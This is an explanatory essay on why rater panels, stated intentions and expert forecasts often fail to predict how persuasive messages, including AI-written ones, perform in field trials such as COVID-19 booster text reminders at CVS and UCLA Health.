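# Why rater panels often fail to predict how AI-written persuasion performs in the field

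## What it means to measure persuasion

Persuasion researchers study whether a message changes what people think, intend or do. Campaigns, health services and advertisers usually pretest their messages by showing drafts to a rater panel, a group of people who judge how persuasive or appealing each text is, and then send the highest-rated version. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made persuasive text very cheap to produce, and researchers and AI developers now use similar panels to assess how persuasive the models are. A panel's ratings may not match a message's effect on its real audience, partly because "persuasive" can refer to several different quantities.

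In November 2022, the American pharmacy chain CVS sent 492,572 patients a text message about the updated COVID-19 booster. It began with the patient's first name and a line recommending the booster, and ended with "Your booster is waiting for you at CVS" and a booking link. A shorter reminder followed a week later. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compared this text with seven other versions and with no text, across 3.66 million patients. A team of behavioural scientists developed the messages with CVS, so the trial bears on how people judge messages in general and not on AI writing.

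### From a rating to a vaccination

The easiest way to test the CVS text is to show it to fifty people and ask each how convincing it is on a scale from one to seven. The average rating is the text's perceived effectiveness, meaning how persuasive people say a message is or expect it to be. It measures raters' opinions of the text rather than any change in their own views. Raters also read carefully because reading is their task, whereas a patient glances at the text on a phone.

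Researchers can also ask the panel for a forecast, which is more definite than a rating, such as which version will win or how many patients will turn up. Milkman and colleagues collected forecasts from 199 lay people and 163 behavioural scientists with doctorates. The forecasters saw the exact texts, learned what share of patients got a booster without any reminder, and predicted the share for each version. Unlike a rating of six out of seven, such a prediction can be checked against the result, though it is still a belief about other people.

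Unlike either of those measures, a survey experiment tests whether a message changed people's views. It recruits participants, gives the message to some of them at random, and then asks everyone about their own views. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents, while a placebo group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point index of support for such policies, people who had talked to the chatbot scored 0.36 points higher than the placebo group, and 0.21 points higher five weeks later. Because the groups were randomly assigned, this gap measures the chatbot's effect without anyone having to judge its eloquence. As Chen and colleagues point out, however, the design doesn't test whether the message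 would get people's attention in the first place. Campaigns spend heavily to get that attention, whereas a survey supplies exposure (whether a person receives and attends to a message at all) by design.

For the booster, the survey might ask whether participants intend to get vaccinated within a month. An intention is closer to the act than an attitude is, but stating one takes no effort, and people forget or never find the time to follow through. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, describes a video about COVID-19 vaccination that raised people's stated likelihood of getting vaccinated in online experiments. When researchers added a link to the video to a real text message sent to patients, uptake did not rise. The online participants saw the video, while the patients only got a link to it, so the gap between intention and action may not explain the different results.

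A click on the booking link is real behaviour, and a computer can count clicks within hours. Advertisers rely on the click-through rate, how often people click an ad or headline when it appears. For CVS, clicks would miss patients who walk in and include people who click out of curiosity but never book.

A study can also measure vaccination itself. Milkman and colleagues used CVS's records to count the boosters that patients received at any of its pharmacies within 30 days. This is a field trial, a randomised study that records what people do in ordinary life, but even its outcome measure has limits. The records omit boosters that patients got elsewhere, so some of the gain could come from people who switched provider. A 30-day window also cannot separate vaccinations that the text caused from those it merely brought forward, so the researchers looked again at 90 days.

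These measures can disagree badly even when they come from the same people. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, followed 5,324 Swedes whom they had encouraged to get a booster in early 2022. Some received only the encouragement, while others could also earn $20 for themselves, or a $20 donation to charity, by getting the booster within 30 days. The experiment tested payments rather than wording, but few experiments have taken so many of these measures at once.

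| Change compared with no incentive, in percentage points | $20 for the participant | $20 for charity |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to get the booster within a month | +2.5 (could be chance) | −4.0 |
| Clicks the appointment link | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| Gets the booster within 30 days | +13.0 | +4.7 |
| Has the booster after 22 months | +8.6 | +0.6 (could be chance) |

Anyone who had only the data on intentions would have dismissed the payment as ineffective and withdrawn the donation as harmful. Yet in the group without an incentive, people who said they intended to get the booster were 35 percentage points more likely to get it within 30 days than people who did not. Intentions predicted which people would get the booster but not which incentives would work. Statisticians call the ability to predict which treatments will work trial-level surrogacy. According to Campos-Mercade and colleagues, intentions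 failed to predict this because the incentives made people who already intended to get the booster more likely to follow through. A reminder may well work in the same way, in which case a question about intentions would miss much of its effect.

### Reading the result of a trial

Both trials assigned treatments at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, health, enthusiasm for vaccines and every other trait, including unmeasured ones, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or luck. The comparison also needs a control group. At CVS, 492,573 patients got no reminder during the 30 days, and 5.09% of them got the booster anyway. Without this group, the company would have seen about 6% of its texted patients get the booster but could not have known that most of them would have done so without a text.

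Averaged over the eight versions, the texts raised uptake from 5.09% to 6.14%. This is an absolute increase of 1.05 percentage points and a relative increase of 21%, two figures that give very different impressions. By 90 days, uptake in the control group had reached 9.65% and the texts' advantage was 0.90 points, so the relative increase had fallen to 9% although the absolute increase had changed little.

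The measured effect also includes sampling error, the difference between groups that arises by chance. Suppose CVS had texted only 1,000 patients and left another 1,000 alone. At the rates above, about 61 people in the first group and 51 in the second would get a booster, a difference of ten. But the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is also about ten people, or one percentage point. The usual 95% range would run from about ten fewer vaccinations to about thirty more, so the trial could not show whether the text was useful, useless or harmful. Milkman and colleagues had around 490,000 patients in most groups, which reduced the standard error to 0.05 percentage points. It was 0.11 points for the 50,000 patients whose version included a free ride to the pharmacy.

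### Three ways a panel can fail

A panel can put the messages in the wrong order. Both groups of forecasters expected the free ride message to work best at CVS, but it came seventh out of eight. Across the eight versions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none) was −0.01 for lay people and 0.24 for the behavioural scientists. These forecasters misjudged these eight messages, but eight is too few to tell us much about forecasters in general. A standard 95% interval around 0.24 runs from roughly −0.56 to 0.81. The mistake also made fairly little difference, since only 0.26 percentage points separated the best version from the worst.

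A panel can also rank messages correctly but misjudge the size of their effects. Lay forecasters expected 25% of patients offered a free ride to get the booster, and the scientists expected 12%; the true figure was about 6%. For every version, the lay estimates of the gain were 6 to 21 times too high, and the scientists' were 2 to 7 times too high. Reminders have added up to four percentage points in places where uptake was higher, so Milkman and colleagues suspect that forecasters did not allow for how few patients were getting boosters in the first place. Such errors are even harder to see with plain ratings, because a gap between 5.8 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into vaccinations. Most real gaps are also modest. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 kinds of message variation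 and found small average differences.

The most harmful failure is missing a backfire, a message that moves people the wrong way. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. The repetition made the messages more tiring to read and lowered support for measures against climate change among participants with an unfavourable view of scientific authority, but support rose among those with a favourable view. A panel drawn from the second group would have missed the backfire. The usual rating scale makes this worse, because it runs from "not at all persuasive" to "very persuasive" and has no option for "makes me less willing". An A/B test, which shows different versions to different parts of a live audience, can also miss a backfire, because it produces a winner even if every version does harm. Detecting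 the harm requires a control group that sees no message. False alarms also happen, as with the Swedish intentions about the charity donation.

A panel can be judged fairly only against a reliable field result. Suppose a panel always picks the better of two messages, and it compares the best and worst CVS texts, which have a true gap of 0.26 percentage points. In a field test with 1,000 patients per message, the worse text will come out ahead by chance about 40% of the time. With 10,000 per message, this will still happen about 22% of the time. A researcher who ran many of the smaller tests would conclude that the panel was barely better than guessing. Small panels add noise of their own, so a weak match between ratings and field results can come from the panel, the field test, or both.

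### Why people use panels all the same

O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, acknowledges that message designers would like to pretest on behaviour but that this is commonly not practical. The CVS trial needed a national pharmacy chain and millions of patients, and two planned versions still failed to go out. The Swedish researchers waited 22 months for their last outcome. An advertiser with forty drafts and a Friday deadline will use a panel or skip testing, since a panel is much easier to arrange. The CVS forecasts took only 362 people and a questionnaire.

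Safety matters more when testing AI. Researchers should not release a model's propaganda or medical falsehoods to the public to learn whether they persuade people. They can have a panel judge the texts in private, or show them to people in a survey experiment and debrief the participants afterwards. One study tested AI-written propaganda this way on 4,116 online recruits.

That study is one of seven in Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which pools experiments comparing AI and human persuaders. Of its twelve comparisons, eight measured attitudes or policy views, two perceived effectiveness, one intentions and one behaviour (whether people taking an online quiz complied with the persuader). All twelve used online recruits. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*,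 likewise note that earlier experiments on AI persuasion measured only changes in belief.

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, and not all of the case against ratings applies to them. Survey experiments compare randomly assigned groups, can detect when a message backfires, and do not depend on anyone's insight into what persuades. O'Keefe also provides evidence that their rankings of messages hold up. He compared results within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was an attitude, an intention or a behaviour.

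The most direct test with AI seems to conflict with O'Keefe's finding. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, then measured both support and actual signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on support had almost no relation to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). Telling the model to argue with facts about the issue nearly tripled the shift in support compared with other instructions, but made no visible difference to signatures. With only 15 data points, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. A second study of eight persuasion strategies also found no clear relation, but all eight raised signing by similar amounts, which left little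 variation to predict. O'Keefe's evidence comes from ordinary message variations rather than conversations with a chatbot, so both findings may be right for the kind of persuasion they studied.

Even the signatures came from people the researchers had paid to talk to a chatbot, for an average of seven minutes. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that the effect of digital content on a population depends on both how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them. An experiment with paid participants cannot measure how many people would see the content outside the study.

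## Ratings and forecasts of human-written messages

Health campaigns relied on rater panels long before language models could write advertisements, and OpenAI has since used ratings in a similar way to assess its own models. The older research on these panels covered only human-written messages. It mostly compared ratings with attitudes and intentions reported in surveys, so it is only indirect evidence of how a panel's choice would perform in the field.

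In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) pooled 40 results from studies in which people rated a message's persuasiveness and reported their own attitude towards what it recommended. People who found a message convincing tended to agree with it. The correlation between rating and attitude was 0.41, after an upward correction because imprecise questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. They concluded that ratings had proved valuable for developing campaigns.

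In 2018 O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a more direct check. He gathered 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had recorded both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of pairs. With only 151 pairs, the 95% range runs from about 50% to 66%, so the result did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance. O'Keefe also compared whole rankings in 35 studies. On average, the order of the messages by rating had a correlation of −0.05 with their order by effect, which is effectively no relation.

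The 58% figure and the correlation of 0.41 can both be true, because the correlation comes from comparing people with one another and the 58% comes from comparing messages.

### Correlations across people and across messages

O'Keefe worked out the difference in a 2019 essay. A small invented example shows the problem. Three people see message A and three others see message B. Each person rates the message's persuasiveness from 1 to 7, then reports an attitude on the same scale, with higher numbers meaning more agreement.

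| | Ratings | Average rating | Attitudes | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

Among the people who saw each message, those who rated it higher also agreed with it more. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and agreement is about 0.83, twice the figure that Dillard, Weber and Vail found. But B has the higher ratings even though A persuades more, so a campaign that chose by ratings would broadcast the less persuasive message.

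The correlation of 0.83 comes from multiplying how far each person's rating is above or below the average rating by how far the same person's attitude is above or below the average attitude (both averages are 4.5). The six products add up to 14.5. Differences among people who saw the same message contribute +16, and the difference between the messages contributes −1.5. Dividing 14.5 by 17.5, the largest total that scores with this spread could reach, gives 0.83. If the ratings had favoured the better message by the same margin, the difference between the messages would have contributed +1.5 and the correlation would have been 1. The campaign's decision depends entirely on the sign of this contribution, but it is so small relative to the +16 that the correlation is high even though the sign is negative.

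O'Keefe's general argument is that correlations don't depend on averages. If everyone who saw message A scored one point higher on attitude, A's average would rise by a point, but the correlation between their ratings and their attitudes would stay the same. That correlation therefore carries no information about A's average, and choosing between messages requires comparing averages. O'Keefe goes slightly too far in holding that a correlation across people can never bear on the ranking of messages. If the correlation pooled across messages were exactly 1, everyone would fall on a single rising line, and the ratings would rank the messages correctly. Real studies come nowhere near that, and in one of O'Keefe's invented examples, a correlation of 0.96 across people goes with a completely reversed ranking of three messages.

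People who rate an ad highly tend to agree with it afterwards, or even to quit smoking. O'Keefe suggests that this is because ratings partly reflect how ready a person already was to change. For example, a smoker who has set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking ad convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. If only the first has tried to quit six months later, the ratings will have predicted this correctly even if the ad had no effect on either of them. Several surveys fit this explanation. Smokers who have tried to quit before, or who smoke less, tend to rate anti-smoking ads higher, and people who had taken an HIV test in the past year gave higher ratings to messages recommending one.

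Ratings can differ as much between groups of raters as between ads. *Youth's Awareness of and Reactions to The Real Cost* reports how young people rated four ads from *The Real Cost*, the US Food and Drug Administration's anti-tobacco campaign for young people. On a five-point scale, the ads' average ratings ranged only from 3.91 to 4.08. Non-smokers who were not open to smoking gave an average of 4.05, while those who were gave 3.87, a gap about as large as the one between the highest- and lowest-rated ads. Such differences do little harm if one panel rates every draft, but if a different panel rates each draft, a few extra sceptics on one of them can change which draft wins.

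### The evidence in favour of ratings

Tobacco researchers have continued to defend ratings. Seth Noar, who studies health communication, and three colleagues pooled six studies that followed people after they rated campaign messages. Higher ratings were correlated with stronger intentions to quit (0.26) and more actual quitting (0.20), and each study found a link with at least one outcome. Because the ratings came first, later quitting can't explain them, but smokers who were already planning to quit may have rated the ads more highly. These are correlations across people, so they don't show which ad a campaign should use, but they can help it find the smokers who are most likely to quit, a use that O'Keefe himself proposes for ratings.

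Another defence of ratings is that judging a message to be effective helps persuade the person judging it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) compared this causal model with the reverse, in which being persuaded leads to the favourable judgement. The first model fitted better in four datasets of between 140 and 237 people each, and an experiment with 119 people also supported it. The researchers argued that ratings are therefore valid indicators of persuasiveness before a campaign begins. But a campaign needs to compare ads, and even if admiring an ad does help persuade the person who admires it, a less admired ad may persuade more people by some other route, such as frightening them.

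In *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*, Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz (2013) came closer to the comparison a campaign needs by averaging the ratings for each ad instead of analysing them person by person. Their 1,139 smokers each watched four ads, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and then reported whether they intended to quit. O'Keefe objects that nobody can attribute an intention to one ad when the smoker has just watched four. The random draw would in principle let a statistician separate the ads by comparing smokers who saw a given ad with those who did not, but only about 46 smokers saw each one. The standard error on the difference between two ads would therefore be about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary), which is as large as the typical difference between two versions of a message.

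A randomised trial of vaping prevention ads provides better support. Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents*, recruited 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who were at least slightly open to vaping. One group watched three *Real Cost* ads about harm to health, another watched three about addiction, and a control group watched three videos in which a narrator read neutral text on topics such as how vaping products are made. The viewing took place over three weekly sessions. A week after the last session, participants answered questions about how open they were to vaping, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

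Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, then compared these answers with the participants' ratings. Participants rated the *Real Cost* ads higher than the neutral videos in the first session, and by the fourth session the adolescents who had watched the ads were less open to vaping, with an average score of 2.18 against 2.36 in the control group. The ratings therefore put the two kinds of video in the right order. O'Keefe's objection does not apply here because the study compared messages using a randomised control group.

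That order was easy to get right, though, because almost any panel would prefer a professionally made campaign film to a narrator reading black text on a white screen. Campaign planners usually have to choose between two professional films, and the trial provides almost no evidence about that choice because the two sets of *Real Cost* ads worked about equally well. Openness to vaping ended at 2.16 among those who saw the health ads and 2.21 among those who saw the addiction ads, a difference that could easily be chance. The health ads provoked more negative emotion in every session, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their viewers were also less open to vaping straight after the first session than viewers of the addiction ads, but Noar and colleagues could no longer detect a clear difference a week later. Choosing the ads with the stronger immediate reaction would have brought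 little or no lasting benefit.

Ma and colleagues also compared ratings of the message itself, such as whether it is convincing or grabs attention, with ratings of its likely effect on behaviour, such as whether it would put the viewer off vaping. In their statistical model, ratings of likely effect accounted for all of the ads' influence on openness to vaping, and ratings of the message for only a little of it. This may be a reason to prefer questions about likely effect, but this part of the analysis again depends on a correlation across people, because the adolescents were randomly assigned the videos they saw but not the ratings they gave. Questions about likely effect are also close in meaning to the outcome, so an adolescent who says that an ad puts them off vaping will probably also say that they do not expect to vape.

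Raters can pick messages that work better than no message but not consistently better than a standard one. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, which tested COVID-19 messages, participants in two pretests rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to see one of four messages or none. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidance compared with no message, but across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity initially seemed to, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the study under nearly identical conditions about two weeks later. They suspect that the first result was a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

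### How much messages differ

Near-ties of this kind are common. O'Keefe and Hoeken expressed the difference between two forms of a message as a correlation between which form people saw and how far it persuaded them. Across 30 kinds of variation, covering 280,591 participants, the median of the average differences was about 0.10. At that size, a random person who saw the better form would be more persuaded than a random person who saw the worse one about 56% of the time. The average difference was 0.07 in favour of messages that told a story over those that made the case without one. It was 0.02 between messages that stressed the gains from acting and those that stressed the losses from not acting, which researchers have compared in 165 studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken emphasise that these figures are differences between forms, so a small one is compatible with both forms working well.

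The average differences also don't reliably predict the results of the next campaign. For each variation, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall. This is wider than a confidence interval, which only describes uncertainty about the average. Strong threats beat weak ones by 0.10 on average, but the prediction interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55, so in some settings the strong threat would do considerably worse. For 28 of the 30 variations, the interval included results in both directions. The two exceptions were giving more evidence instead of less and a sales technique in which the persuader first says something odd and confusing, then gives a reason to agree.

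O'Keefe and Hoeken recalculated the intervals under particular conditions to test whether the right choice depends on the audience and the topic, as many persuasion researchers would argue. Of the 93 recalculated intervals, 90 still included effects in both directions. So a particular pair of messages can differ by much more than 0.10, and a panel that could predict which message would be more persuasive would be valuable. It would have to judge from the individual messages, though, because general rules about what persuades people help so little.

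Small differences between messages also explain how the correlation of 0.41 could coexist for so long with such poor rankings. Suppose each person sees one of two messages, and which one they see has a correlation of 0.10 with their attitudes and also with their ratings. Suppose too that ratings and attitudes have a correlation of 0.41 among people who saw the same message. The pooled correlation is then about 0.42 if the ratings favour the better message and about 0.40 if they favour the worse one. With so small a gap, a researcher could not tell from the pooled correlation whether a panel always chooses the better message or always chooses the worse one.

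The same small differences make O'Keefe's 58% slightly weaker evidence against panels. If an experiment shows each message to 50 people and the true difference is 0.10, the worse message will come out ahead by chance about 16% of the time. Even a perfect panel would agree with the experiment in only 84% of pairs, and a panel that was right 62% of the time would score 58%. With a true difference half as large, a panel could be right 71% of the time and still score 58%. Noisy experiments may therefore explain part of the poor result. They could explain most of it only if the messages were nearly equal in effect, in which case choosing the better one would have gained the campaign little.

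Advertising research has found a similar success rate using a different measure of effectiveness. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* compared ways of predicting which of two ads for practical, carefully considered purchases people had remembered better a day later. Copy testing, which means trying an ad out on consumers, was right for 59% of the pairs, and expert judgement was right for 55%. Scoring each ad against a list of persuasion principles was right for 75%, which is difficult to reconcile with O'Keefe and Hoeken's results. The use of recall as the measure may explain the discrepancy, because the features that make an ad memorable need not make it persuasive.

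### Forecasts by political professionals

Campaigns pay consultants on the assumption that experience makes them better judges of messages than ordinary raters. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption. They first ran a survey experiment on 172 messages about 21 political issues, which produced 67,215 respondent-message observations. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages had worked. The practitioners worked for political campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). They made about 15 predictions each, and the laypeople made about three.

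Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would be more persuasive. Laypeople expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did, and once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than laypeople's. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and of those who considered themselves experts on the issue. Knowing that political messages usually have small effects is useful for setting a budget but not for choosing between two scripts.

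Broockman and colleagues' results do not favour, as a general explanation, the popular idea that campaign staff predict poorly because they are unlike the voters they need to win over. The laypeople were much closer to the audience and did no better, and the practitioners' demographics and sources of information did little to explain which of them were accurate. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford suggests that young, cosmopolitan and very political staffers mistake what appeals to them for what appeals to swing voters. That may happen in some campaigns, but Stafford also reports, from an interview with Broockman, that the practitioners did not agree with one another about which ads would work. If they shared a mistaken theory of persuasion, their errors should have looked more alike.

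The survey experiment used to score these forecasts was also imprecise. It had about 390 observations per message. If those observations are treated as independent, with no adjustment for what respondents thought beforehand, the experiment would correctly order two messages whose true effects differed by 0.05 standard deviations only about three times in four. Some correct forecasts will therefore have been scored as wrong. Individual accuracy can also understate a panel's accuracy, because averaging cancels out some of the members' errors. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, combining several people's predictions improved their accuracy substantially. However, averaging helps only if the individual predictions contain some information, and forecasts that barely beat chance contain little.

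The study tested the 172 messages in a survey experiment, so it cannot show how they would have performed in a real campaign. O'Keefe's comparison of outcomes in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* gives some reason to think that they would rank in the same order. But the survey left out exposure, and practitioners may be good at judging what gets attention and poor at judging what persuades. If so, the study did not test the skill that campaigns pay them for.

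Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects, as forecasters did for the CVS booster texts, and their predictions were worse for Democrats, whom the messages had largely failed to influence. Results from seven messages are too few to outweigh those from the 172 in Broockman and colleagues' study. The experts may also have been more accurate only because they expected smaller effects, which was the one advantage practitioners had in that study.

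Campaigns can run survey experiments instead of asking people for forecasts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of such tests, covering 617 campaign ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The ads varied in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and it was hard to predict which would do best. Even a small advantage is worth finding when a campaign will show its ad to millions of voters, and forecasts are a poor way to find it.

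## Text messages for COVID-19 boosters

In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared ratings and forecasts with vaccination records for 314,824 patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian health system. Most of the studies in the previous section compared them with the results of other surveys. People wrote all the messages, so this is indirect evidence about AI-written persuasion, but online participants and patients saw nearly identical texts.

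The patients had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccination and could now get the bivalent booster, which targeted the Omicron variants as well as earlier ones. Between 18 October and 1 November 2022, each patient received either one of 14 text messages or none, at random. Saccardo and colleagues used California's immunisation registry and linked health records to see who got the booster within four weeks. The registry covers pharmacies and clinics across the state, so it avoids a weakness of the CVS trial, which missed boosters given outside CVS.

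Without a reminder, 12.39% of patients got the booster. Thirteen of the 14 messages raised that rate by 0.73 to 1.93 percentage points. The other raised it by 0.27 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.82, so it may have had no effect.

### Three ways of choosing a message

The study consisted of three trials that ran at the same time, each testing messages from a different source.

The first trial used ideas that had already worked in the field. One was the phrase "claim your dose", which the researchers hoped would make patients feel that the vaccine already belonged to them. Another was a strong recommendation from UCLA Health's doctors. This idea came from a Czech study in which more people got vaccinated after researchers corrected their mistaken beliefs about how much doctors supported the vaccine.

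For the second trial, the researchers surveyed 533 people about COVID-19 and the booster, then wrote three messages to correct common misconceptions. One explained how the booster differed from earlier vaccines, one clarified who was eligible, and one warned that healthy adults develop severe or lasting symptoms more often than many people realise. A fourth message praised patients for completing their first course ("Great job protecting your health"), on the theory that people like to act consistently with their past behaviour. A fifth combined this praise with the first message's explanation.

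While the trial was running, 1,774 American adults who were eligible for the booster took part in an online survey experiment. Each read one of these five messages or a simple reminder, and imagined that it came from their healthcare provider. They rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and reported on a similar scale how likely they were to get the booster. The researchers pooled the three factual messages, then compared that group and each of the two praise messages with the simple reminder. Persuasiveness ratings were 0.33 to 0.91 points higher than for the reminder, and intentions to get the booster were 0.39 to 0.42 points higher. The least certain of the three gains in intentions had a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.71, so all three were unlikely to be due to chance.

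The third trial tested text messages suggesting that patients get a flu shot at the same appointment, an idea that the researchers found intuitive and that pharmacies were already promoting. Forty attendees at two behavioural science conferences and 498 laypeople saw two versions of this message alongside a simple reminder, and chose the one they expected to lead the most patients to get the booster. Among the attendees, 85% chose one of the flu messages, as did 93% of the laypeople, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing. The favourite in both groups, chosen by 60% of the attendees and 70% of the laypeople, told patients that they could "save time by bundling two vaccines".

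In two online experiments, 989 eligible adults each read one of the three messages. Those who read a flu message rated it 0.43 points more persuasive than others rated the simple reminder (95% interval 0.22 to 0.63), but their intentions to get the booster were only 0.10 points higher (−0.15 to 0.35), which could easily be chance.

### Results among the patients

| Comparison | Change in booster uptake, percentage points | 95% interval |
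|---|---|---|
| Any reminder, compared with none | +1.13 | 0.83 to 1.43 |
| "Claim your dose", compared with simple reminders | +0.79 | 0.30 to 1.28 |
| Doctors' recommendation, compared with no reminder | +1.32 | 0.76 to 1.88 |
| Doctors' recommendation, added to "claim your dose" | +0.09 | −0.40 to 0.59 |
| Facts about the booster or COVID-19, compared with a simple reminder | +0.30 | about −0.27 to 0.87 |
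| Flu shot at the same visit, compared with a simple reminder | −0.25 | −0.83 to 0.34 |

None of the wording that had done well online produced a detectable gain over a simple reminder. The estimates for the two messages with praise were within about 0.12 points of zero, with intervals extending about 0.7 points either side. The flu message, which most experts and laypeople had picked as the winner, ranked last of the 14 and was the only one that did not clearly beat sending no message. Like the political practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study, the behavioural scientists had no visible advantage over laypeople.

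For the flu messages, stated intentions were less misleading than ratings or forecasts. They showed no clear benefit from mentioning the flu shot, which matches what happened among the patients, whereas ratings or forecasts would have led a campaign to choose the flu messages with confidence. For the messages in the second trial, all the online measures showed improvements that did not appear among patients.

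### A video that few patients watched

UCLA Health had already seen a similar mismatch with first doses. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports the field trial behind the video example that UCLA Anderson Review describes. The trial covered 93,354 patients (average age 73) who had just become eligible for the vaccine in early 2021. In the control group, 13.89% got a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks, and a text reminder raised that share by 3.57 percentage points.

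Half of the patients who received a reminder got a link to a two-minute video addressing common misconceptions about COVID-19 and the vaccines. Independently, half were told to "claim your dose", making four versions of the message. Dai and colleagues also tested these versions in three online experiments with 3,181 people in total. The video slightly increased people's stated interest in getting vaccinated, while "claim your dose" had no detectable effect. Among the patients, the video had no detectable effect on vaccinations, but "claim your dose" raised them by 1.09 percentage points at UCLA Health, or 0.9 points when counting doses from any provider.

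The online participants had to watch the video, but fewer than 21% of the patients who received the link chose to. Low exposure could therefore explain the video's result even if it was persuasive. If the video raised vaccination by two percentage points among those who watched it, the average gain across everyone who got the link would be about 0.4 points. A trial of this size would miss a gain that small about seven times in ten.

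"Claim your dose" worked on patients but not on online participants. Low exposure can't explain the difference, since both groups received the phrase in the text itself. Dai and colleagues suggest that people may not anticipate how much such language will motivate them. They also note that the outcome measures and the two samples differed too much to identify the cause. For example, the online participants were mostly in their thirties and forties. Political differences are an unlikely cause, because the online results were generally similar for Democrats and Republicans.

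### How well earlier field results carried over

In *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action*, Kish quotes Saccardo's summary of the booster study, that approaches from past field studies "worked again" while those backed by online studies or experts did not. The evidence points in that direction, but the approaches were not compared on equal terms.

The doctors' recommendation was given an easier test than the messages from the second and third trials. It did better than no message, but so did every message in the second trial, and the design could not separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of getting a reminder. When the researchers added the endorsement to a message that already contained "claim your dose" and a booking link, they detected no further benefit.

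"Claim your dose" was the only idea from earlier field trials that clearly improved on other reminders. Its advantage of 0.79 points was close to the 0.9 points in 2021, even though many of these patients had received similar texts before. Messages can be compared fairly between the three trials because patients were randomly assigned across all of them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the messages differed in other ways. Those with "claim your dose" also mentioned that the patient's medical records showed they were eligible, which the simple reminders did not. In a preplanned comparison, adding "claim your dose" and a booking link to the doctors' recommendation raised uptake by 0.37 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.97.

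UCLA Health, where the phrase had first succeeded, used it again to promote another dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. This was about as easy a test as possible of whether a field result would carry over. Even so, a campaign manager there who relied on the 2021 trial would have chosen a better message than one who relied on the online ratings, the intentions or the forecasts.

### Testing the explanations

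The arguments in the second trial may have failed because patients had heard them before. UCLA Health had emailed patients about the booster in September, and many had probably received texts about COVID-19 vaccination from the city of Los Angeles or from pharmacies. But the online participants had also lived through two years of vaccine campaigns, and the same arguments still raised their intentions. Familiarity would explain the difference only if the patients had heard the arguments much more often than the online participants, which the study did not measure. The success of "claim your dose" also shows that repetition had not made all wording ineffective.

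Another possibility is that patients, unlike the online participants, did not read the arguments closely. Inattention is a good explanation for the video but a weaker one for the booster texts, which required no extra click. The reminders raised uptake, so at least some patients noticed them. Patients who read only the opening lines would have missed most of the factual arguments. But they would have seen the praise in the two messages that included it, because it came before the news about the booster, and neither message showed a detectable gain. Inattention may still have contributed, since nobody recorded how much of each text patients read.

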